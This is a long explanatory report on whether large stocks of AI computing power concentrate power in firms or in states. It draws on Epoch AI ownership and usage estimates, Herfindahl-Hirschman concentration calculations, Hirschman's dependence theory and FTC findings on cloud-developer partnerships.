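# Does control of large computing stocks concentrate power in states or in firms?

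## What does it mean to control compute, and when is that power?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The most capable AI systems need large amounts of compute, which only a few companies and countries can supply. Researchers in AI governance, economics and international relations therefore ask whether a large stock of it gives the holder power over others, and whether that power ends up mainly with firms or states. The answer depends a good deal on what they mean by "control" and "power", which writers on the subject use loosely.

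### Chips, data centres and the two uses of compute

An AI chip does many simple calculations at once, which is what AI models need. Examples include Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that measures trends in AI, puts their price at tens of thousands of dollars each. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

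A data centre houses the chips, links them so that they can work on one problem, and supplies power and cooling. One of the largest is the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Developers use this capacity to train models and to run them. In training, they pass huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, but that a popular model needs thousands to serve its users. Even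 before ChatGPT, inference took more compute than training. Google put inference at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

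Without compute for training, a company cannot build a competitive model of its own. Even if it already has a model, it still needs compute for inference to serve customers. This also applies to anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count misleads. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total performance. You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, compared how many 16-bit operations each type of chip can perform per second, which amounts to this sum over all types k:

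H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of type k) × (speed of type k ÷ speed of an H100)

A company with 100,000 chips that each run 2.5 times as fast as an H100 has 250,000 H100-equivalents. By January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect what a cluster can do, so two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equally good for training.

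### Six kinds of control

At least six kinds of actor can have a hold on the same chips, and each can do something different with it.

- The maker can refuse to supply more. TSMC is in this position, and so is ASML, the Dutch company that alone produces the lithography machines TSMC needs.
- The owner decides who uses the chips and can disconnect them. Google, for instance, owns TPUs and rents them out through its cloud service.
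- The renter directs the chips' work for as long as the contract runs. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out.
- The host has the land, the grid connection and the permits. Several Gulf states host foreign-owned data centres on these terms, as Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, describes.
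- The government with legal authority over the owner can give it orders, including orders about chips abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, according to Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*.
- The financier can refuse the next loan, or claim the assets if the borrower stops paying. A fund that lends to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own and borrow against one data centre, can do both.

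All six can apply to a single data centre. Imagine one in the Gulf with chips from Taiwan, an American owner, a British developer as tenant and a loan from a private fund. The chipmaker has already delivered, so it can withhold only replacements and additions. The host country can cut off the electricity but may not have the staff to run the site itself. The US government can order the owner to shut out the tenant, which works if the owner obeys.

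Richardson and colleagues distinguish two legal grounds for a state's jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens in its territory, and under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad. Both can apply to the same site. US companies operated 48 per cent, by investment value, of the 775 projects outside the United States in their sample, so the overlap is common. But they caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control, which depends on the state's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities add the nationality of the chip vendor as a further level. Their scheme does not include tenants or lenders.

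### When control becomes power

Power here means the ability to set terms that others must accept because they lack an adequate alternative. The idea owes much to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book centres on what he called the influence effect. In Eichengreen's summary (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*), a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself.

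Suppose a large country buys half of a small neighbour's exports, and these purchases make up 2 per cent of the large country's imports. If the trade stops, the neighbour loses half its export income, while the large country has to find other suppliers for 2 per cent of its imports. Both governments know this, so the smaller one has reason to give way on other matters to keep its market, even if the large country never stops the trade.

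A compute owner's power over a user depends less on the size of its stock than on the difference between what each would lose if they parted. An alternative supplier reduces the user's dependence only if the user can actually switch to it. A hospital that could move to another cloud provider, but would need a year to rebuild its software, depends on its present provider for that year. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) makes a similar point about people's rights. It argues that concentrated power does most harm where those affected cannot negotiate, obtain a review or change provider, and that a rival product they could use only in theory does not help them.

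A supplier can exploit dependence by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offers a simple way to see which matters more. Let θ be the share of a product's cost that goes on one input. For small changes,

percentage change in the product's cost ≈ θ × percentage change in the input's price

Chips need gallium, and China refines almost all of it. But each chip uses so little that gallium's share of the cost, θ, is close to zero. A higher gallium price would hardly change the cost of a chip, so the real danger is that supply stops. Compute, by contrast, is a large share of AI developers' costs. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. If compute makes up 70 per cent of a developer's costs, a 10 per cent rise in its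 price adds about 7 per cent to the total. Whoever sells compute to developers can therefore put pressure on them by raising prices, without refusing to supply them.

A company that owns a large stock of chips may still be unable to use it against anyone. It may have leased the chips out for years, need the rent to pay its debts, or face a court if it cuts a customer off. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, though they thought this might change. This is weak evidence either way, because providers may lack power, or their customers may already comply, so that providers never have to carry out a threat. The evidence is clearer for governments. American export controls have kept chips from Chinese buyers, and IAPS treats them as the best sign that someone can control compute, if imperfectly.

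Dependence also gives the weaker side a reason to escape it. Ereli describes how China responded to the controls by developing its own chips, factories and cloud services, though it still trails at the leading edge. Hirschman criticized his own 1945 argument in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978).

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or talent

AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern because of four properties. They rate compute high on all four and no other input high on any.

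A large compute cluster is detectable because it needs a great deal of power and a very big building. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, would draw more than 25 megawatts. Sites have grown far beyond that. The power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the newest ones must be even harder to hide. But outsiders need the operator's records to learn which models a data centre trains, because a satellite image does not show this.

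Compute is also excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can cut off everyone else's access. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict, because others can easily copy them once they are published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

An inspector can quantify compute, unlike the talent of a research team, by counting chips and looking up their specifications. A few companies also dominate several steps of chipmaking, so anyone who wants to direct the flow of chips needs to persuade or coerce only a handful of suppliers.

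None of this depends on who does the governing. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for company executives as well as officials. They discuss a chip that slows down or stops unless its digital licence is regularly renewed. A regulator could use this mechanism to enforce export controls, and a chip company could use it to enforce its own terms of service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control of this kind favours the few states that produce chips, and that established AI firms could capture it or authoritarian governments could abuse it. Governance regimes can use identical hardware, and in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes them by who holds the right to decide: private owners, a regulator, or a community of users who pool the resource.

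The four properties would also be useful to a cartel. When companies agree to hold back supply, each of them gains by secretly selling more. To keep the agreement going, they must notice cheating, measure it and shut out newcomers, and it helps if there are few of them. Compute meets all four conditions, so cloud companies would find collusion easier to police than sellers of data or software would, though it does not follow that they collude.

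### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a version of which Hirschman introduced in 1945. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 50² + 30² + 20², or 3,800. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. US agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6.

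A high concentration score does not prove power. Akimitsu relays the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that a broad figure may not match any market in which buyers choose. How the market is defined matters a great deal for AI. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for 2025 among organisations that produce frontier models, which suggests lively competition. Grouping the developers by country gives 5,539 for the first part of 2026, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the total.

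A low score doesn't prove much either. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the official threshold, but the index doesn't measure how long a customer would need to switch. Akimitsu proposes measuring each step of the supply chain separately. A chipmaker cannot do without lithography, so a score near 10,000 for that step indicates a real bottleneck. This seems right, but it shows only whether the buyer has an alternative, not whether the seller could refuse to sell without serious harm to itself. TSMC carries out about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic fabrication, so ASML could hardly stop selling it lithography machines without greatly damaging its own sales. By Hirschman's test, the two companies depend on each other.

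### Four claims about who gains

The first claim is that firms gain power relative to states, because governments come to rely on systems that only a few companies can build and run. Ereli notes that some observers already call this a "technopolar" order. The second is that states gain power relative to firms, because every data centre is on some government's territory and every owner is subject to some government's courts. The third is that a few states gain power relative to the rest. Ereli places the United States and China at the top of a hierarchy, with most countries at the bottom. The fourth is that lenders gain power relative to both firms and states, because companies that build faster than their earnings allow must borrow on whatever terms they can get.

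Some of these claims are compatible. American companies could gain power over foreign governments while the US government gains power over American companies. Hirschman's test also applies to lenders, who have power only if borrowers cannot go elsewhere. In August 2026 Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI examined the build-out of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If that is correct, the strongest borrowers probably still have a choice of lenders.

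## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI compute?

No public register shows who owns the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate it. Some search for data centres and add up the chips in each one. This method gives locations and several years of data, but it misses most of the stock because companies do not disclose many of their sites. Other researchers start with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google and a few other vendors have delivered, and work out who received them. This second method covers nearly the whole stock but does not show where the chips are.

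### How the public sector's share fell

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They included a system if it used AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They ran web searches for every 12-day window since 2019, used a language model to pull possible systems out of more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China.

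In 2019 companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset, and governments and universities owned about 60 per cent. By 2025 companies owned about 80 per cent and the public sector about 15 per cent, with joint projects making up the rest. According to Epoch AI, public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over this period, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

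In June 2023, the largest system in the dataset was Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis with about $7 billion of hardware. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each. Governments usually build a few systems for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve millions of users.

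The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and its coverage varies by company. It includes an estimated 43 per cent of Meta's compute, 20 per cent of Microsoft's, 10 per cent of Amazon's, less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's compute. Pilz and colleagues therefore give no shares for individual companies. They trust the shift to private ownership because it is large and appears across the whole dataset. If anything, the true shift is larger, because companies, unlike public bodies, often do not announce their machines.

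Governments knew what existed when public laboratories ran the leading machines. Companies are less open, so governments increasingly lack data on the compute inside their own borders, which affects the balance of power between firms and states. Pilz and colleagues suggest governments could require companies to report their largest systems and total capacity.

### Who owns the chips

To work out who owns AI chips, Epoch AI estimates how many each vendor has delivered, mostly from revenue and prices, and then divides them among buyers, according to its *Methodology*. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group.

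The owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify, because Nvidia does not disclose how much each customer buys. It does disclose that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using estimates from financial analysts, who put Microsoft's share well above anyone else's, and checks the result against each company's spending on capital equipment. It estimates the chips held by xAI and by CoreWeave, a younger cloud company that rents out mainly AI chips, from the power and chip capacity of their data centres.

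Epoch AI reports that the five largest American owners, the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs supplied nearly 4 million of those H100 equivalents, so Google depends less on Nvidia than the other four do.

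Epoch AI had earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The difference comes from a double count that it corrected in April 2026. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). The five companies' 14.2 million H100-equivalents would be 68 per cent of a world total of 21 million and 71 per cent of a total of 20 million.

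CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, xAI about 550,000 and Tesla about 120,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's *FAQ* attributes the remaining 16 per cent or so to smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories.

This data does not list governments separately. But outside China, nearly everything that governments and universities own directly must fall within that 16 per cent, most of which may belong to smaller cloud companies. The public sector's share is therefore probably well below the 15 per cent that Pilz and colleagues found.

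Many governments outside the United States support projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which are meant to make a country less dependent on foreign compute. Sales to these projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. But companies appear to own most of the projects, so they increase the compute a country hosts more than the compute its government owns.

### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 per cent

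Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of computing performance was in the United States in March 2025 and about 15 per cent was in China. Nine months later, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The two figures for China differ mostly because they count different things. Foreign ownership of chips in China explains little of the gap. Epoch AI thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, and it knows of no American hyperscaler that runs Nvidia's China-only chips there.

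One cause is that the 15 per cent compares systems by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's ownership data uses 8-bit arithmetic, which newer chips do much faster. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in H100-equivalents, on a basis similar to Epoch AI's: 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. These add up to 1,010,000, so on that measure China had at most 11 per cent.

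The date of an estimate also matters, because the world's stock, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025 while the Chinese share fell. A dataset that captures a tenth to a fifth of the world's systems can also shift noticeably when researchers find one more large site.

The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which a count by location should include. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, close to 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the total up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume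 each is likely to handle. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

The median is about 3 per cent of world compute. Adding it to the 5 per cent that Chinese companies bought openly gives 8 or 9 per cent, close to the newest figure for the share located in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

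None of these numbers includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is an Oracle customer. Chips it rents from Oracle outside China count as Oracle's by ownership and the host country's by location, although a Chinese company decides how to use them.

A similar comparison suggests that American companies own a good deal of compute abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla together hold about 79 per cent of the world's stock, but the United States hosts only 72 per cent of it. American companies would therefore own at least about 7 per cent of the world's compute outside the country, and more if foreigners own some of the compute inside it. The two figures cover slightly different periods, so the exact gap is uncertain.

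### Who uses the chips

Owners of AI chips rent out much of their stock, and two of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
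|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than others. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, from which the researchers estimated its number of chips. They got a similar result from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion that year. For Anthropic, they rely partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which gives a figure of 1.4 gigawatts. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because the company runs mostly on two sites in Memphis that outsiders have studied closely. Google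 and Meta do not disclose how many of their chips go to their AI laboratories, so DeepMind may have had either more or less compute than OpenAI.

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An Amazon campus in Indiana had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total. Some companies that rent out compute also compete with their customers. Google rents to Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

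Anthropic may come to own some of its compute instead of renting all of it. It has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which designs them with Google, and Broadcom has spoken of delivering 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

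The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold about 20 million by then (a later estimate than the 15 million Epoch AI gave in January), but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share was therefore 38 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. The paper, written before the September estimates came out, concluded that the five probably had less than half.

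Much of the remaining compute runs systems that few people associate with the AI race. Google allots about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. In mid-2025, Meta was using about half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Other compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and image, biology and robotics systems.

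Counting some AI compute requires judgement. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the chips. Counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI works through an illustration in which the two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

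share after t years = 20 per cent × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

If recent growth continued, the share of the world's AI compute used by two companies that own little of it would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent in five. This is only an extrapolation, and growth at that pace would soon require more chips than the industry can build. But if it held even for a few years, the two companies could be using most of the world's compute, and the gap between owning compute and directing it would be much wider than today.

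### How concentrated is ownership?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of squared percentage shares, so it requires a figure for each owner. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for all five hyperscalers. The table uses a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (per cent) | Share squared |
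|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25 | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71.25 | 1,239 |

The other 28.75 per cent belongs to owners whose shares are mostly unknown, but the index for firms lies between roughly 1,240 and 1,360. If thousands of tiny owners held this remainder, the squares of their shares would add almost nothing, and the index would stay at about 1,240. The index would be highest if a few large owners held it. CoreWeave is probably the largest of them, with 4.3 per cent, so at most there would be six owners of that size and one smaller, which would add about 120 points.

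That is about as concentrated as a market of seven or eight equal-sized companies. US agencies would call such a market moderately concentrated, and it is far less concentrated than AI chipmaking, where TSMC makes almost all the chips.

Now group the same chips by the owner's home country. The five hyperscalers are all American, so their shares count as one:

71² = 5,041

This is a minimum, because CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla are also American. Including them raises the US share to about 79 per cent and the index to around 6,200 with China included. If every remaining owner outside China were also American, the index would be about 9,050. The real figure must be lower, because some of the remainder belongs to companies in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore.

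The same stock is about four or five times as concentrated by country as by firm. Some increase was expected, because (a + b)² is always larger than a² + b² and so combining owners can never lower the index, but an increase this large was not. If the five hyperscalers were each based in a different country, and those countries had no other large owners, the two scores would be nearly equal. The country score is so high because the biggest owners all have the same home government.

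Measuring concentration by location gives much the same result. The United States has 72 per cent of compute and China has 10 per cent, so the index is at least 72² + 10², or 5,284. This calculation does not depend on how analysts divide Nvidia's sales among Microsoft, Meta and other firms.

The country score supports the claim that a few states gain power relative to the rest. It is weaker evidence that the US government has gained power over American firms, because it treats all of those firms as a single owner. This assumption is accurate only to the extent that the government can tell the firms what to do with their chips. If it cannot, the firm score is more realistic, and customers can choose among several competing companies.

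### How far the figures could be wrong

Most estimates of companies' shares of AI compute rely on a few analysts. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's sales by company draws mainly on Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, whose estimates cover 2024 or run to January 2025. Epoch AI had to extend them through 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. The totals are also sensitive to individual mistakes. The Oracle error, a single double count, moved the hyperscalers' share by about four percentage points.

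Errors of that size would not change the comparison between firms and countries. Google would have to own about a third of the world's compute, instead of a quarter, for the firm index to pass 1,800. The American share would have to drop to 42 per cent or less for the country index to fall below 1,800.

Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely, assigning chips to the company that seems to control them without applying strict legal or financial criteria. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI counts the whole site as xAI's. Some chips serve as collateral for loans, and the figures cannot show how much a lender could claim if a borrower stopped paying.

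Military and secret state systems are the largest unknown. After American sanctions on several Chinese supercomputing centres, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the standard public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. A search for sites will miss a secret cluster, but sales data can include it. A secret American cluster of Nvidia chips would still be in the world total, either among the "Other" owners or under the cloud company that runs it, though nobody could tell from the total that an army was using it. Neither method would detect chips that a government made in secret.

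The H100-equivalent measures training capacity better than inference capacity. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. It has about a seventh of an H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference tasks because of its fast memory. Figures in H100-equivalents may therefore understate Chinese companies' capacity to serve users. The problem is growing because newer chips are improving faster at inference than at arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

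All the ownership shares describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction. They totalled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than double the stock at the end of 2025. Three of the 60 largest sites were in China.

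The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. For much of 2025, the four hyperscalers other than Meta made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, all five together made up only slightly more than half, and Nvidia said that its other customers were growing faster. Many of those customers are also American, so the firm index could fall without much change in the country index.

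## How could a large compute stock give a company power over rivals and public institutions?

Some writers worry that five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and they describe several ways an owner could use its compute to gain power. It could keep rivals out of the market for AI models, or make researchers and public bodies depend on it. It could also spend its profits on political influence, or use AI to replace people whose cooperation it now needs. The evidence is strongest for the claim about keeping out rivals, because US officials have read some of the contracts. The argument about replacing people is mostly a forecast.

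### Why large developers have lower costs

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why a few large companies may come to dominate the market for foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains once and can then adapt to many tasks. Training is expensive. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, cost about $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and each extra answer costs very little. Therefore,

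average cost of an answer = F ÷ q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of answers the model produces and c is the cost of producing one more. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training, and each answer costs 1 cent to produce. A developer that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of 2 cents. One that sells 10 billion has an average cost of 11 cents, so the larger developer can make a profit at prices that would ruin the smaller one.

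Training has also become more expensive, with spending on compute for the leading models roughly tripling every year over about 15 years. This limits how many developers can survive:

number of developers ≤ M ÷ F

Here M is the money all the developers together have left after paying to run their models. If F triples every year while M only doubles, a market with room for nine developers has room for six a year later and four the year after. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing pressure towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve a market more cheaply than several can. But they do not know whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

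So far the number of competing AI developers has grown. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model, and the first version of Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted a highly concentrated market. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models 17 months after its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to Bertrand competition, where sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until almost no profit remains.

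Language model developers continued to compete. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. Only eight developers offered the best quality available at some price, but three years earlier there had been two. A developer usually kept that position for only a few months.

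This is good evidence against a monopoly in models today. It is weaker evidence about compute, because many of the new developers rent from the same few companies. In 2023, three providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Low prices also may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also competed at a loss for years, until the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Unlike many platforms, ChatGPT does not become much more useful to one person when others join. But Korinek and Vipra name other forces that could leave only a few developers, including rising training costs, users' reluctance to switch, and the head start that a leading developer gets from using its own models to build the next ones. Some developers no longer sell at cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports a positive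 cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

### How a cloud owner can hold back a rival

A cloud company that also sells AI models competes with some of its customers. It can refuse them compute, make them wait, charge them more or make it expensive for them to leave. Economists call this foreclosure. Korinek and Vipra's main example is Microsoft. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while Microsoft was developing its own models, so it could have withheld compute from OpenAI.

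In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google alone, more than Google had invested.

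Some of the terms limited how the developers could compete. At least one contract effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the cloud partner had it. The developer also could not offer business customers a substantially better model than the one on the partner's cloud. The cloud companies received confidential information about their partners' models, finances and customers, which they could use to build competing products.

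Moving to another cloud provider can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their clouds, so a developer that uses those chips must also rewrite the software that controls them if it moves elsewhere.

Developers without such a partner struggled to get chips, and some waited months to rent any. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips.

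A shortage could explain much of this without any plan to exclude rivals. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and their information from the companies ends in September 2024. British regulators examined Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic and closed both cases. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, partly dissented from the FTC's release of the report. In *Cloud and Competition Policy*, lawyers at Troutman (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Microsoft is also no longer OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier, and OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave too.

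Whether an owner would want to cut off a rival depends on what it would give up. Let R be its yearly profit from renting to the rival, P the yearly profit to be made from the rival's customers, and d the share of those customers who would move to the owner's own model. Refusing to rent pays only if

d × P > R

If R is $10 billion and P is $30 billion, the owner must win over more than a third of the rival's customers. A company with a popular model might manage that, but one with a weak model would lose the rent and gain little.

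Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, so they would damage their own investment by cutting off its compute. But the same investment gives them a reason to hold back compute from Anthropic's competitors. The FTC staff raised this possibility but did not report a case of it.

Common ownership of a cloud company and a developer also has benefits. When the two are separate and each adds a profit margin, the customer pays both, while a single company may charge less. A long contract or a share in the developer also makes it easier for a cloud company to accept the risk of building a supercomputer to suit one developer.

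An owner can also use its models to favour some businesses over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing the rule in public-utility law that similar customers pay similar prices for similar service.

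### What universities and regulators cannot check

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that academic freedom means less when researchers cannot afford to examine the most important systems. They can study small models and efficient methods, but without industrial-scale compute they may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their largest models.

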